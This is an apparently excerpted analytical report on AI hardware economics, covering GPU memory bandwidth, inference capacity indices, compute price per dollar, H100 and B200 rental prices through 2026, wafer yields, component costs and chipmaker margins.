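| H100 (2022) | 3.35 | 295 | 591 |
| B200 (2024) | 8 | 281 | 563 |
| Rubin (2026) | 19.2 | 208 | 911 |

Memory bandwidth grew 29% a year from the P100 to the H100, and 55% a year from the H100 to Rubin. It has grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic speed since 2022, mainly because the one large jump in peak speed from Tensor Cores had already happened. It kept pace with 8-bit arithmetic speed until Rubin, which does 8-bit arithmetic almost four times as fast as the B200.

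Bandwidth has grown by a factor of two to three with each GPU generation, but latency, the delay between requesting data and receiving it, has not improved, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The delay matters most when a system produces each token in about a millisecond or less. Software can hide part of it by planning all the work for a token in advance, so that arithmetic, memory reads and communication overlap. SemiAnalysis reports that one such program, TileRT, reached up to 500 tokens per second for each user on a B200 server running GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights.

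More memory can also reduce the arithmetic a server must do. When memory is full, the server discards some stored contexts and must compute them again if their sessions continue. According to Nexithon Technologies, the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested this on a server with eight B300s running 512 coding-agent sessions for eight hours. With HBM alone, 60% of the work of reading inputs repeated earlier calculations. Adding a shared store of flash memory for contexts raised output per GPU 3.7-fold. WEKA has a commercial interest in this result, but the test held the GPUs constant, so faster arithmetic does not explain the gain.

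### Links between chips

Models too large for one chip run on several, which must exchange results as they work. The roofline rule applies here too, with the link's bandwidth in place of the memory's. Nvidia's link, NVLink, carries around 1 terabyte per second for an H100, less than a third of the chip's memory bandwidth. The H100 must therefore do about 1,000 16-bit operations for each byte it exchanges, or the link will limit its speed. PCI Express, the standard connection inside computers, is about seven times slower and raises the requirement to roughly 7,000.

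For this reason, engineers put the chips that communicate most on the fastest links. NVLink typically joined eight GPUs in a server until Nvidia extended it to racks of 72 with the Blackwell generation. Traffic between racks still uses slower networks. Jung (2025) argues in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* that communication between GPUs often takes up most of the running time in large systems. Jung's company, Panmnesia, sells interconnect technology, and the claim overstates communication's share of the running time in well-run training.

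*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's H100s reached 38% to 43% of their dense 16-bit peak while training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. These figures count only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. Utilisation was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, where each group of chips had a smaller share of every batch to work on. It fell to 38% when Meta trained on much longer texts. At 41%, an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations per second. The rest of the peak is lost to communication, waiting for other chips and operations that are not matrix multiplications. This loss is much smaller than when generating text for one user, which leaves more than 99% of the peak unused.

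### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes Epoch AI's index, which compares chips by the inference they can do. The index models a fixed set of agentic workloads and accounts for how many requests each chip serves at once, how fast each user receives text and how much the chip produces in total. Its unit is the GB300-equivalent. The GB300 is the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells with its own CPUs.

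By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Part of the gain comes from the links between GPUs. Each GPU has about 1.9 times as much capacity in a rack of 72 as in a server of eight.

A hypothetical example shows how modest hardware improvements can greatly increase the number of users a server can handle. Suppose a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, which leaves 140 for users' contexts. Eight B200s, at 180 gigabytes each, have 1,440 and leave 940. The server has 2.25 times as much memory but can hold 6.7 times as many users. It is no slower for each user, because bandwidth has grown too. Reading the entire memory takes 24 milliseconds on the H100s and 22.5 on the B200s. Spreading one copy of the model over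 72 B200s leaves 173 gigabytes per chip for contexts, compared with 117.5 in the eight-B200 server and 17.5 in the H100 server. The links between the chips must be fast enough for them to work as one machine, or the extra users will have to wait while the chips exchange data.

Tests on real systems show gaps of the same order. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many a system can run at once while meeting targets for response time and speed. A GB300 in a rack supports 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4, a 41-fold difference, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The gap is this large even though the H200 has more and faster memory than the H100. NVIDIA ran the comparison with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and credits the 72-GPU links for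 part of the lead. The speed target probably widens the gap too, because a system that can barely meet it with a few users scores close to zero, however much text it could produce for users willing to wait.

Li applies the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A shift in the mix of chips can explain such a difference even if no chip improves after its sale. By the index, a GB300 provides ten times as much inference capacity as an H100 for each unit of 8-bit speed. Suppose these were the only two chips, with H100s supplying 70 units of 8-bit speed and GB300s supplying 30. If a year later the H100s supply 100 units and the GB300s 160, total 8-bit speed has grown from 100 to 260, or 2.6 times. Inference capacity, counting each GB300 unit as ten,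 has grown from 370 to 1,700, or 4.6 times.

This kind of growth slows once most chips in use are the newer type, unless the next generation brings a similar jump in memory and links. The 4.6-fold figure also applies only to long agentic tasks, which depend unusually heavily on memory. Short chats need less memory for context and would probably show a smaller gain. Peak speed is still the better guide for training.

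## What buyers pay for computation

Faster chips make computation cheaper only if their prices rise more slowly than their speeds. Speed per dollar is a chip's peak speed divided by its launch price. The hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company also depends on how scarce chips are at the time.

### Launch prices and speed per dollar

Launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose 14.8% a year between 2007 and 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, and so doubled about every five years. For the best chip of each year the rise was 22.7%, a doubling every 3.4 years. Both rates include general inflation. Growth in speed per dollar follows from growth in speed and growth in price:

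1 + growth in speed per dollar = (1 + growth in speed) ÷ (1 + growth in price)

At 16 bits, speed grew 62.3% a year and price 14.8%, so speed per dollar grew by a factor of 1.623 / 1.148 = 1.414, or about 41% a year. A direct regression on speed per dollar gives 40.8% at 16 bits and 31.3% at 32 bits. The best chip of each year improved a little more slowly, by about 37% a year at 16 bits, because its price rose faster.

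Memory improved far less for the money. Memory size per dollar grew 9.0% a year and bandwidth per dollar 7.8%, rates that double them in about eight and nine years respectively. Memory is usually the limit when generating text, so buyers who mainly do that have gained much less from each dollar than the 41% suggests.

The price data are also less reliable than the speed data. Nvidia rarely announces an official price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the GPUs they studied from the per-dollar analysis because they had no reliable price for them.

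Epoch AI's estimates are similar. Its first study, of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the 26 models common in machine learning. Epoch AI suspected that the second trend was faster partly because researchers had switched to better GPUs, and preferred an estimate of 2.5 years. Its 2023 study found doubling times of 2.1 years for machine-learning chips (39% growth a year) and 2.5 years for GPUs in general (32%). At the rates from Del Sozzo and colleagues, speed per dollar doubles every 2.0 years at 16 bits and every 2.5 years at 32 bits.

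Some estimates give the yearly rise in speed per dollar and others the yearly fall in price per unit of speed, which makes them easy to misread. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the price of 16-bit speed fell 30% a year. A buyer who pays 70% as much for the same speed gets 1 / 0.70 = 1.43 times as much speed per dollar, so speed per dollar grew 43% a year. Similarly, the 24% yearly fall that Baily and other economists report is equivalent to growth of 32%.

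### Does an H100 give 17 times as much as a P100?

Epoch AI states that the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 but performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The P100 launched at $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 at $34,000 in 2022. Whether the seventeenfold figure is right depends on the numerical precision at which the chips are compared.

| What the comparison counts | H100 relative to P100 | H100 relative to P100, per dollar |
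|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed, ordinary cores | 6.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 16-bit speed | 47 times | 7.8 times |
| 8-bit speed on the H100, 16-bit on the P100 | 93 times | 16 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.6 times | 0.8 times |

Only the third comparison comes close to Epoch AI's number. Epoch AI's hardware database has a field for a chip's highest speed in any format of 8 bits or more, which is the 8-bit speed for the H100 and the 16-bit speed for the P100. Using Huang's figure of 19 trillion operations per second for the P100, instead of 21.2 trillion, gives a ratio per dollar of 17. Epoch AI almost certainly reached its number this way. It fairly describes the gain for a developer who moved from 16 to 8 bits, but at equal precision the gain is about 8 times.

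A 17-fold gain over six years is 60% a year, while a 7.8-fold gain is 41%, the same as the long-run trend. Epoch AI's own doubling time of 2.5 years, given on the same page, would produce only a 5.3-fold gain over six years.

Speed per dollar on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic barely changed over the six years (first row of the table), because prices rose as fast as speed. Nearly all of the improvement in speed per dollar came from Tensor Cores and number formats with fewer bits.

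Because these were partly one-off improvements, the long-run trend overstates what buyers have gained in a typical recent year. The table below uses Epoch AI's launch prices for the P100, A100 and H100, and figures from Zheng and colleagues for the V100 and B200.

| Chip | Launch price | Price per trillion 16-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | $5,700 | $269 |
| V100 (2017) | about $11,500 | $92 |
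| A100 (2020) | $15,000 | $48 |
| H100 (2022) | $34,000 | $34 |
| B200 (2024) | $40,000 | $18 |

The V100's Tensor Cores cut the price of 16-bit speed to about a third in a single year. In the seven years from the V100 to the B200, speed per dollar rose by a factor of about 5.2, or 26% a year, which doubles it every three years instead of every two. The 26% is a rough figure because there are few chips and their prices are uncertain, but it is a better guide than 41% to 16-bit gains if there isn't another jump like the V100's.

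### What buyers chose to buy

Epoch AI has also estimated performance per dollar for the chips buyers actually bought, rather than for the chips on offer at launch prices. It divided the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. Performance is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, at whichever precision gives the highest result. Performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

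Performance per dollar rose unevenly. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were still spending mostly on the H100 and H200, and then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Blackwell. A trend fitted across a single switch like this depends heavily on where it starts and ends. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Some of the gain is also available only at 4 bits. The GB300 offers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 and the GB200 1.76 times, but most of the GB300's lead over the GB200 disappears at 8 or 16 bits.

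By the same measure, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much computation per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times as much. The comparison favors Google's and Amazon's chips because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their suppliers, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. A customer renting a TPU from Google would also pay Google's margin, so the advantage would be much smaller.

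### Rental prices since 2023

Many AI developers rent their chips from the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, or from "neoclouds", which specialise in GPUs. On-demand customers pay by the hour with no commitment, but most of the money goes into contracts lasting from several months to five years, at privately negotiated prices.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The contract column below shows the middle half of one-year contract prices from surveys of providers and customers. The composite index also includes advertised prices and gives extra weight to the largest clouds, which charge more.

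| Period | One-year contract, per H100-hour | Composite index, per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | not available |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | not available |

Contract prices fell by over 40% from early 2023 to October 2025, then rose from about $1.70 to $2.35 in five months. The composite index hardly moved during that rise, probably because providers seldom change their advertised on-demand prices. When demand rises, they run out of chips before they raise prices, and on-demand H100s were sold out from February 2026. An index of advertised prices can therefore miss the start of a shortage.

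SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that this reversal surprised most observers, who had expected H100 rents to drop as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Demand for inference, particularly from AI agents and from image and video generation, grew faster than supply. Memory prices also rose sharply, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or cancelled new installations. Customers who could not get Blackwell chips competed for older ones, and some renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. The market research firm TrendForce cites a Chinese report of an H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 and valued at 3 million yuan after more than a year of use.

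Prices for the rest of 2026 come from several measures that do not form one series. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, cites the trading platform Ornn for an H100 price of $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month. The cloud company Nebius then raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). In mid-October an index of neocloud transactions was at $2.74 an hour for the H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). The H100, by then four years old, was renting for about as much as it had on one-year contracts in 2023.

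Newer chips became more expensive to rent too. SemiAnalysis put the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026, and Ornn put it at $6.75 in September. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $9.52 on 28 November, and the B300 at $10.85. The B200's price clearly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the three sources use different methods. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices from 75 providers. Its on-demand median for GPUs from 2024 and later rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because more expensive models joined the group. The median for GPUs from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older ones fell from $1.77 to $1.06 despite the shortage.

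By late November, rental prices had begun to diverge. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs, said that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters cost more, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Scarcity has interrupted the fall in rental prices, but these reports suggest the interruption may not last for all buyers.

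During a shortage, much of the benefit of better chips goes to their owners. At Ornn's September prices, a B200 cost 2.06 times as much to rent as an H100 and was 2.27 times as fast at 16 bits, so a customer who switched to the B200 got only 10% more speed per dollar. For a company that bought the chips at their launch prices, the gain in speed per dollar was 93%.

### The cost of a billion billion operations

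Purchase price, lifetime, power and utilisation together determine what an owner pays for computation. A convenient unit is 10^18 operations, or a billion billion.

cost per hour = purchase price ÷ lifetime in hours + power in kilowatts × electricity price per kilowatt-hour

operations per hour = peak speed × utilisation × 3,600

An H100 bought for $34,000 and run continuously for four years, or 35,040 hours, costs 97 cents an hour before electricity. It draws up to 700 watts, and Zheng and colleagues assume that cooling and power delivery add 40%, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity adds 8 cents an hour, for a total of $1.05. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, about what Meta achieved when training Llama 3, the chip performs 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^18 operations cost $1.05 / 1.42, or 74 cents.

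| Chip | Chip cost per hour | Electricity per hour | Cost per 10^18 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | $0.16 | $0.03 | $6.43 |
| H100 | $0.97 | $0.08 | $0.74 |
| B200 | $1.14 | $0.11 | $0.39 |

At these rates, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost $7.4 million on H100s or $3.9 million on B200s. The table probably slightly overstates the newer chips' advantage, since it uses 40% utilisation for all three, and the P100 needs far fewer operations per byte to run at full speed. Electricity is under a tenth of the total cost for the H100 and B200. Even if the data centre drew twice the chips' rated power, as Epoch AI assumes, the H100's cost would rise by only 3%.

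Lifetime and utilisation matter much more. Epoch AI's 2023 study used a lifetime of two years, while some cloud companies spread the cost of their GPUs over six. How long chips really stay in use also affects forecasts of the world's computing power. The study put typical utilisation in training at between 20% and 70%.

| H100 lifetime | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
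| 2 years | $2.84 | $1.42 | $0.81 |
| 4 years | $1.47 | $0.74 | $0.42 |
| 6 years | $1.02 | $0.51 | $0.29 |

The highest and lowest figures for the same chip differ almost tenfold, more than the gap between the P100 and the H100 in the previous table. Generating text for a single user is far more expensive still. The 20 H100s in the earlier example ran at 0.3% of their peak 8-bit speed, and at that speed 10^18 operations would cost about $49.

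### What chip prices leave out

A customer renting an H100 at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour would pay $1.65 for 10^18 operations at 40% utilisation, more than twice the owner's 74 cents. The difference has to cover the owner's other costs, the hours when nobody rents the chip, and the provider's profit.

A GPU needs a server with CPUs, ordinary memory and storage, a network connecting that server to others, and a building with power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's recent sales analysis counts only the price of the accelerator. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of leading hardware divided the price of a complete Nvidia server by its eight GPUs, so its figure includes the server and the links inside it but not the building. If all the other equipment cost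 as much per GPU as the chip, 10^18 operations on an H100 would cost $1.42 instead of 74 cents, not far below the rental price.

A buyer who borrows $34,000 at 10% interest and repays it over four years pays about $10,700 a year, 26% more than the $8,500 in the calculation above. The total also depends on the prices of other goods, which need not follow the chip's price. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, which makes a server more expensive even if its GPUs cost the same. Faster chips help reduce these costs because the same work needs fewer servers and less space.

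### Why AI results get cheaper faster than computation

Most users want an answer or a working program and do not care how many operations it takes. The price of a result is the price of computation multiplied by the amount needed, plus the seller's margin. Developers have been rapidly reducing the amount of computation each result needs.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it cost to run whole benchmarks in science, competition mathematics and software engineering on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score on each benchmark fell by an estimated factor of 5 to 10 a year, based on the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Counting the cost of the whole benchmark matters because newer reasoning models often cost less per token but write many more tokens.

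To separate the causes, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition keeps the price of running these models close to the cost of the hardware, so falling margins should explain little of the drop in price. After dividing out Epoch AI's estimate of hardware progress, the researchers attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, which here include better training data and more efficient model designs. If hardware contributes a factor of 1.3, the two together make a given result 3.9 times cheaper each year. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 for shrinking margins on closed models.

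The split between hardware and algorithmic progress is less certain than the total. The hardware estimate comes from purchase prices and peak speeds, but the cost of inference depends heavily on memory, links and software. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips now generate 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as the previous generation did a year earlier, though a B200 is only 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. Some of what Gundlach and colleagues count as algorithmic progress may therefore come from better systems. Their data end just as H100 rents began to rise, so hardware may have contributed less to falling prices in 2026, or even pushed prices up.

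Prices fell much faster at high scores than at low ones. On the science benchmark, they fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Users who always want the best model have not paid less, because developers keep releasing larger models that reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. AI companies are also spending more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

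## What an AI chip costs to make

Nvidia's B200 launched at about $40,000, but its components cost about $6,400. The processor dies, which do all the arithmetic, account for about a seventh of the component cost, and memory for nearly half. These are estimates by Epoch AI, since chip designers don't publish what they pay for each component.

### How many working dies a wafer yields

A foundry usually charges for whole wafers, including the dies that don't work. The cost of a working die therefore depends on how many dies fit on a wafer and what share of them work. A standard approximation for the first number is:

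dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of a die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the wafer's round edge. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so a 300 mm wafer holds 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. Epoch AI also excludes the outer 3 mm of the wafer, which would lower the count to about 60.

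The simplest formula for yield is:

Y = e^(−A × D)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre. The formula gives the probability that a die has no defects, assuming they land at random and average A × D per die. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 814 mm² die averages 0.814 defects, and 44% of dies, or 28 of the 63, have none. Doubling the defect density would leave only 12. At that doubled density, a 100 mm² die, about the size of a phone processor, would still have a yield of 82%, so a new process node with many defects is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phones. The formula is somewhat pessimistic for large dies, because real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any.

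Designers can also sell imperfect dies, as Nvidia does when it switches off the H100's faulty cores. If we assume that this makes defects in half of the die's area harmless, the yield rises to 67% and the number of usable dies to 42. That yield is close to the 60% that Epoch AI considers most likely for the B200's dies, with 40% as its worst case.

Splitting the chip into smaller dies also raises output. Four dies of 203.5 mm² have the same total area as one of 814 mm², but a defect spoils only a quarter as much silicon. About 300 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and 82% of them have no defects. Those 245 dies make 61 complete chips. The gain depends on testing the dies before joining them, because a chip made from four untested dies would work only 44% of the time (0.816⁴), the same as the single large die.

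| Design | Working chips per wafer | Silicon cost per chip at $17,500 a wafer |
|---|---|---|
| One large die, which must be perfect | 28 | $625 |
| One large die, with defects harmless in half its area | 42 | $417 |
| Four small dies, tested before joining | 61 | $287 |

Small dies need extra circuits to communicate with each other and more complicated packaging, which offsets part of the saving. In the B200, Nvidia joined two dies of about 800 mm² each. This doubled the silicon in each chip but did not improve the yield of the dies.

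### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

TSMC does not publish wafer prices, so the figures come from analysts and industry sources.

| Process node | Epoch AI's estimate | Epoch AI's 90% range | Other reported prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm | $17,500 | $16,000–19,000 | none |
| 4nm | $18,500 | $16,000–20,000 | none |
| 3nm | $20,000 | $17,000–22,000 | $25,000–27,000 |
| 2nm | not estimated | not estimated | about $30,000 |

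TrendForce reports both the higher 3nm price and one that agrees with Epoch AI's lower figure. TSMC's revenue and shipments suggest the lower price is closer. TSMC earned about $25.6 billion from 3nm wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it shipped about 1.19 million of them, which gives about $21,600 per wafer. The rumoured price for A16, a later node, is $45,000 per wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*.

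TSMC's average wafer price rose about 15.9% a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. The total rise was about 140%, while production costs rose 78%. Part of the increase came from customers moving to newer, more expensive nodes, so the price of any one node rose by less. For 2026, TrendForce cited reports of an average increase of 3% to 5% at 5nm and below, the first of four planned yearly rises. The market research firm IDC later put the 2026 increase at more than 5% (Zeng, 2026, *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*).

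Larger increases are due in 2027. Reuters relayed a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC would raise its base prices by 5% to 10%. Customers who order more than they had forecast may pay another 10% to 15%, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that by November, foundries had told Taiwanese chip designers to expect rises of 10% to more than 20%. TrendForce expects the steepest of these for 8-inch wafers, an older size that leading AI chips do not use.

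A more expensive wafer can still make each transistor cheaper if it holds enough additional transistors. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die from TSMC's 5nm family, and Rubin has 168 billion on each 3nm die. If the dies are equally large and have the same yield, the cost per transistor changed by this factor:

(3nm wafer price ÷ 5nm wafer price) × (80 ÷ 168)

At Epoch AI's wafer prices of $20,000 for 3nm and $17,500 for the earlier process, the cost per transistor fell by 46% in four years. If a 3nm wafer costs $27,000, the fall is only 27%. The cost would have fallen by 75% if wafer prices had stayed constant and the number of transistors per die had doubled every two years.

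The decline in cost per transistor may stop at 2nm. According to PhoneArena, cost per transistor would rise for the first time at a major change of node if a 2nm wafer cost 50% more than a 3nm one. To prevent this, TSMC would have to fit 50% more transistors into the same area. But if 3nm wafers cost $25,000 to $27,000, 2nm wafers cost only 10% to 20% more, and 2nm could still be slightly cheaper per transistor. Yields tend to be lower when a node is new, so the first 2nm chips will cost more per transistor than later ones.

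### What the large designers spend on components

Wafers account for a small part of what chip designers spend on components. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that spending on components for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips was $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. The last column of the table gives a range for each component's share. The low end assumes the lowest estimate for that component's cost and the highest estimates for all the others, and the high end assumes the reverse.

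| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Share, first quarter of 2024 | Share, last quarter of 2025 | Range for the last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 52% | 63% | 54–73% |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 19% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Logic (processor) dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 14% | 13% | 9–19% |
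| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 15% | 9% | 7–12% |

Memory accounts for almost two-thirds of the $30 billion increase, mainly because each new chip has more of it. The B300, for example, has about twice as much as the H200. Nvidia was responsible for 77% of component spending in the last quarter of 2025.

To produce these figures, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each type the designers made in a quarter. It starts from sales, shifts them back to when the components were used, and adds chips that were unfinished or unsold. It then converts chips into components:

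logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

memory cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Both formulas include packaging yield to account for the dies and memory lost in failed packages. A similar formula gives the number of packaging wafers, which Epoch AI prices at $12,000 each for the simpler form of CoWoS and $17,000 each for the form that Blackwell chips use. Other parts, such as the circuit board and power delivery, add a fixed $250 to $800 per chip.

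Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. It considers the annual totals more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend on guesses about when each component entered production. The widest range for memory's share was 42–62% at the start of 2024 and 54–73% at the end of 2025. These ranges overlap, but the rise is fairly secure because some errors, such as one in the price of a wafer, would shift the estimates for both quarters in the same direction.

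Nvidia's accounts provide a check on the component costs. In 2025 Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips, which it had made for China and could no longer export. Companies record inventory at production cost, so dividing the $1.9 billion by Epoch AI's estimated cost per H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports.

The estimates end in 2025 and exclude the later rise in memory prices. HBM buyers negotiate private contracts, so it is unclear how much this rise has added to the cost of AI chips, but memory's share of that cost has probably grown further.

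### The components of a B200

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of a single chip.

| Component | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 | 192 gigabytes at about $15 each |
| Packaging | $1,100 | TSMC's packaging revenue divided among the chips |
| Losses from failed packages | about $1,000 | 65% to 95% of packages work |
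| Processor dies | $900 | two dies from a $17,000 wafer |
| Other parts | about $500 | power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing |

A wafer holds 63 dies, of which 38 work at a yield of 60%. By the earlier formulas, each working die costs about $450, and a B200 needs two.

The loss from failed packages is the least certain item, with a range of $420 to $1,700. Each failure destroys about $3,800 of dies and memory. If 80% of packages work, one fails for every four that succeed, which adds $950 to the cost of each good chip. At 90%, the added cost is about $420. According to Epoch AI's later work, Nvidia had fixed an early problem with Blackwell packaging by the end of 2024, and yields kept improving in 2025. At constant memory prices, a B200 from late 2025 may therefore have cost several hundred dollars less to make than estimated.

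Epoch AI puts the component cost of an H200 at $3,480. The B200 costs 1.8 times as much to make and is 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so the production cost per unit of speed fell by about 19% in one generation. Better manufacturing contributed little to this, since both chips use dies made with the same family of 5nm processes.

### Who keeps the difference

At a reported price of $30,000 to $40,000, a B200 has a gross margin of 79% to 84%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, before research, design and other overheads. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's margin on actual sales is probably lower, because it sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks with lower-margin components.

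Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Operating expenses take up little of this margin. In the previous quarter, Nvidia reported operating expenses of $8.2 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion, which left about two-thirds of revenue as operating income.

TSMC's margin is smaller but has been growing faster. It rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026), then slipped to 66.4% in the third quarter, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, iNews24, 2026). *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) attributes the dip to a larger share of 2nm chips, which suggests that the new node is still expensive to run, even with wafers priced at $30,000.

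Nvidia and its suppliers have similar profit margins but earn very different amounts per chip. If a B200 sells for $35,000, Nvidia makes a gross profit of $28,600. TSMC is paid around $2,000 for the dies and packaging and, at its average margin, keeps about $1,300 of that. Memory makers such as SK Hynix receive about $3,700, which includes payment for replacing memory lost in failed packages. Even if the memory cost them nothing to make, their profit per chip would be about an eighth of Nvidia's.

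Google avoids Nvidia's margin by designing its own TPUs, but it still pays Broadcom a margin. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU revenue was $5.46 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2026 and that Google received about 441,000 TPUs in the first calendar quarter. Dividing the two gives about $12,000 per TPU, which is a rough figure because the periods only partly overlap. That is nearly twice the component cost of Nvidia's B200 and about a third of the B200's selling price.

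### Why chip prices need not follow component prices

The gap between cost and price is large enough that Nvidia has several ways to respond when components become more expensive. If the price of memory doubled, the component cost of a B200 would rise from $6,400 to $10,100.

| Nvidia's response | Price | Gross profit per chip | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $35,000 | $28,600 | 82% |
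| Keep the price unchanged | $35,000 | $24,900 | 71% |
| Add the extra cost to the price | $38,700 | $28,600 | 74% |
| Raise the price enough to keep the same margin | $55,200 | $45,100 | 82% |

Nvidia could therefore keep its price the same, raise it by the full cost increase, or raise it by more than five times that amount. Its choice depends mainly on what buyers will pay. If they can switch to a rival's chips, Nvidia has a reason to absorb the increase. In a shortage, it could charge more even if its costs stayed the same.

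Nvidia's recent results suggest that it is absorbing some of the increase for now. It expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That drop of about three percentage points is worth around $4 billion on expected revenue of $130 billion. Possible causes include higher component prices and the switch to Rubin. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, so buyers may bear more of the cost later.

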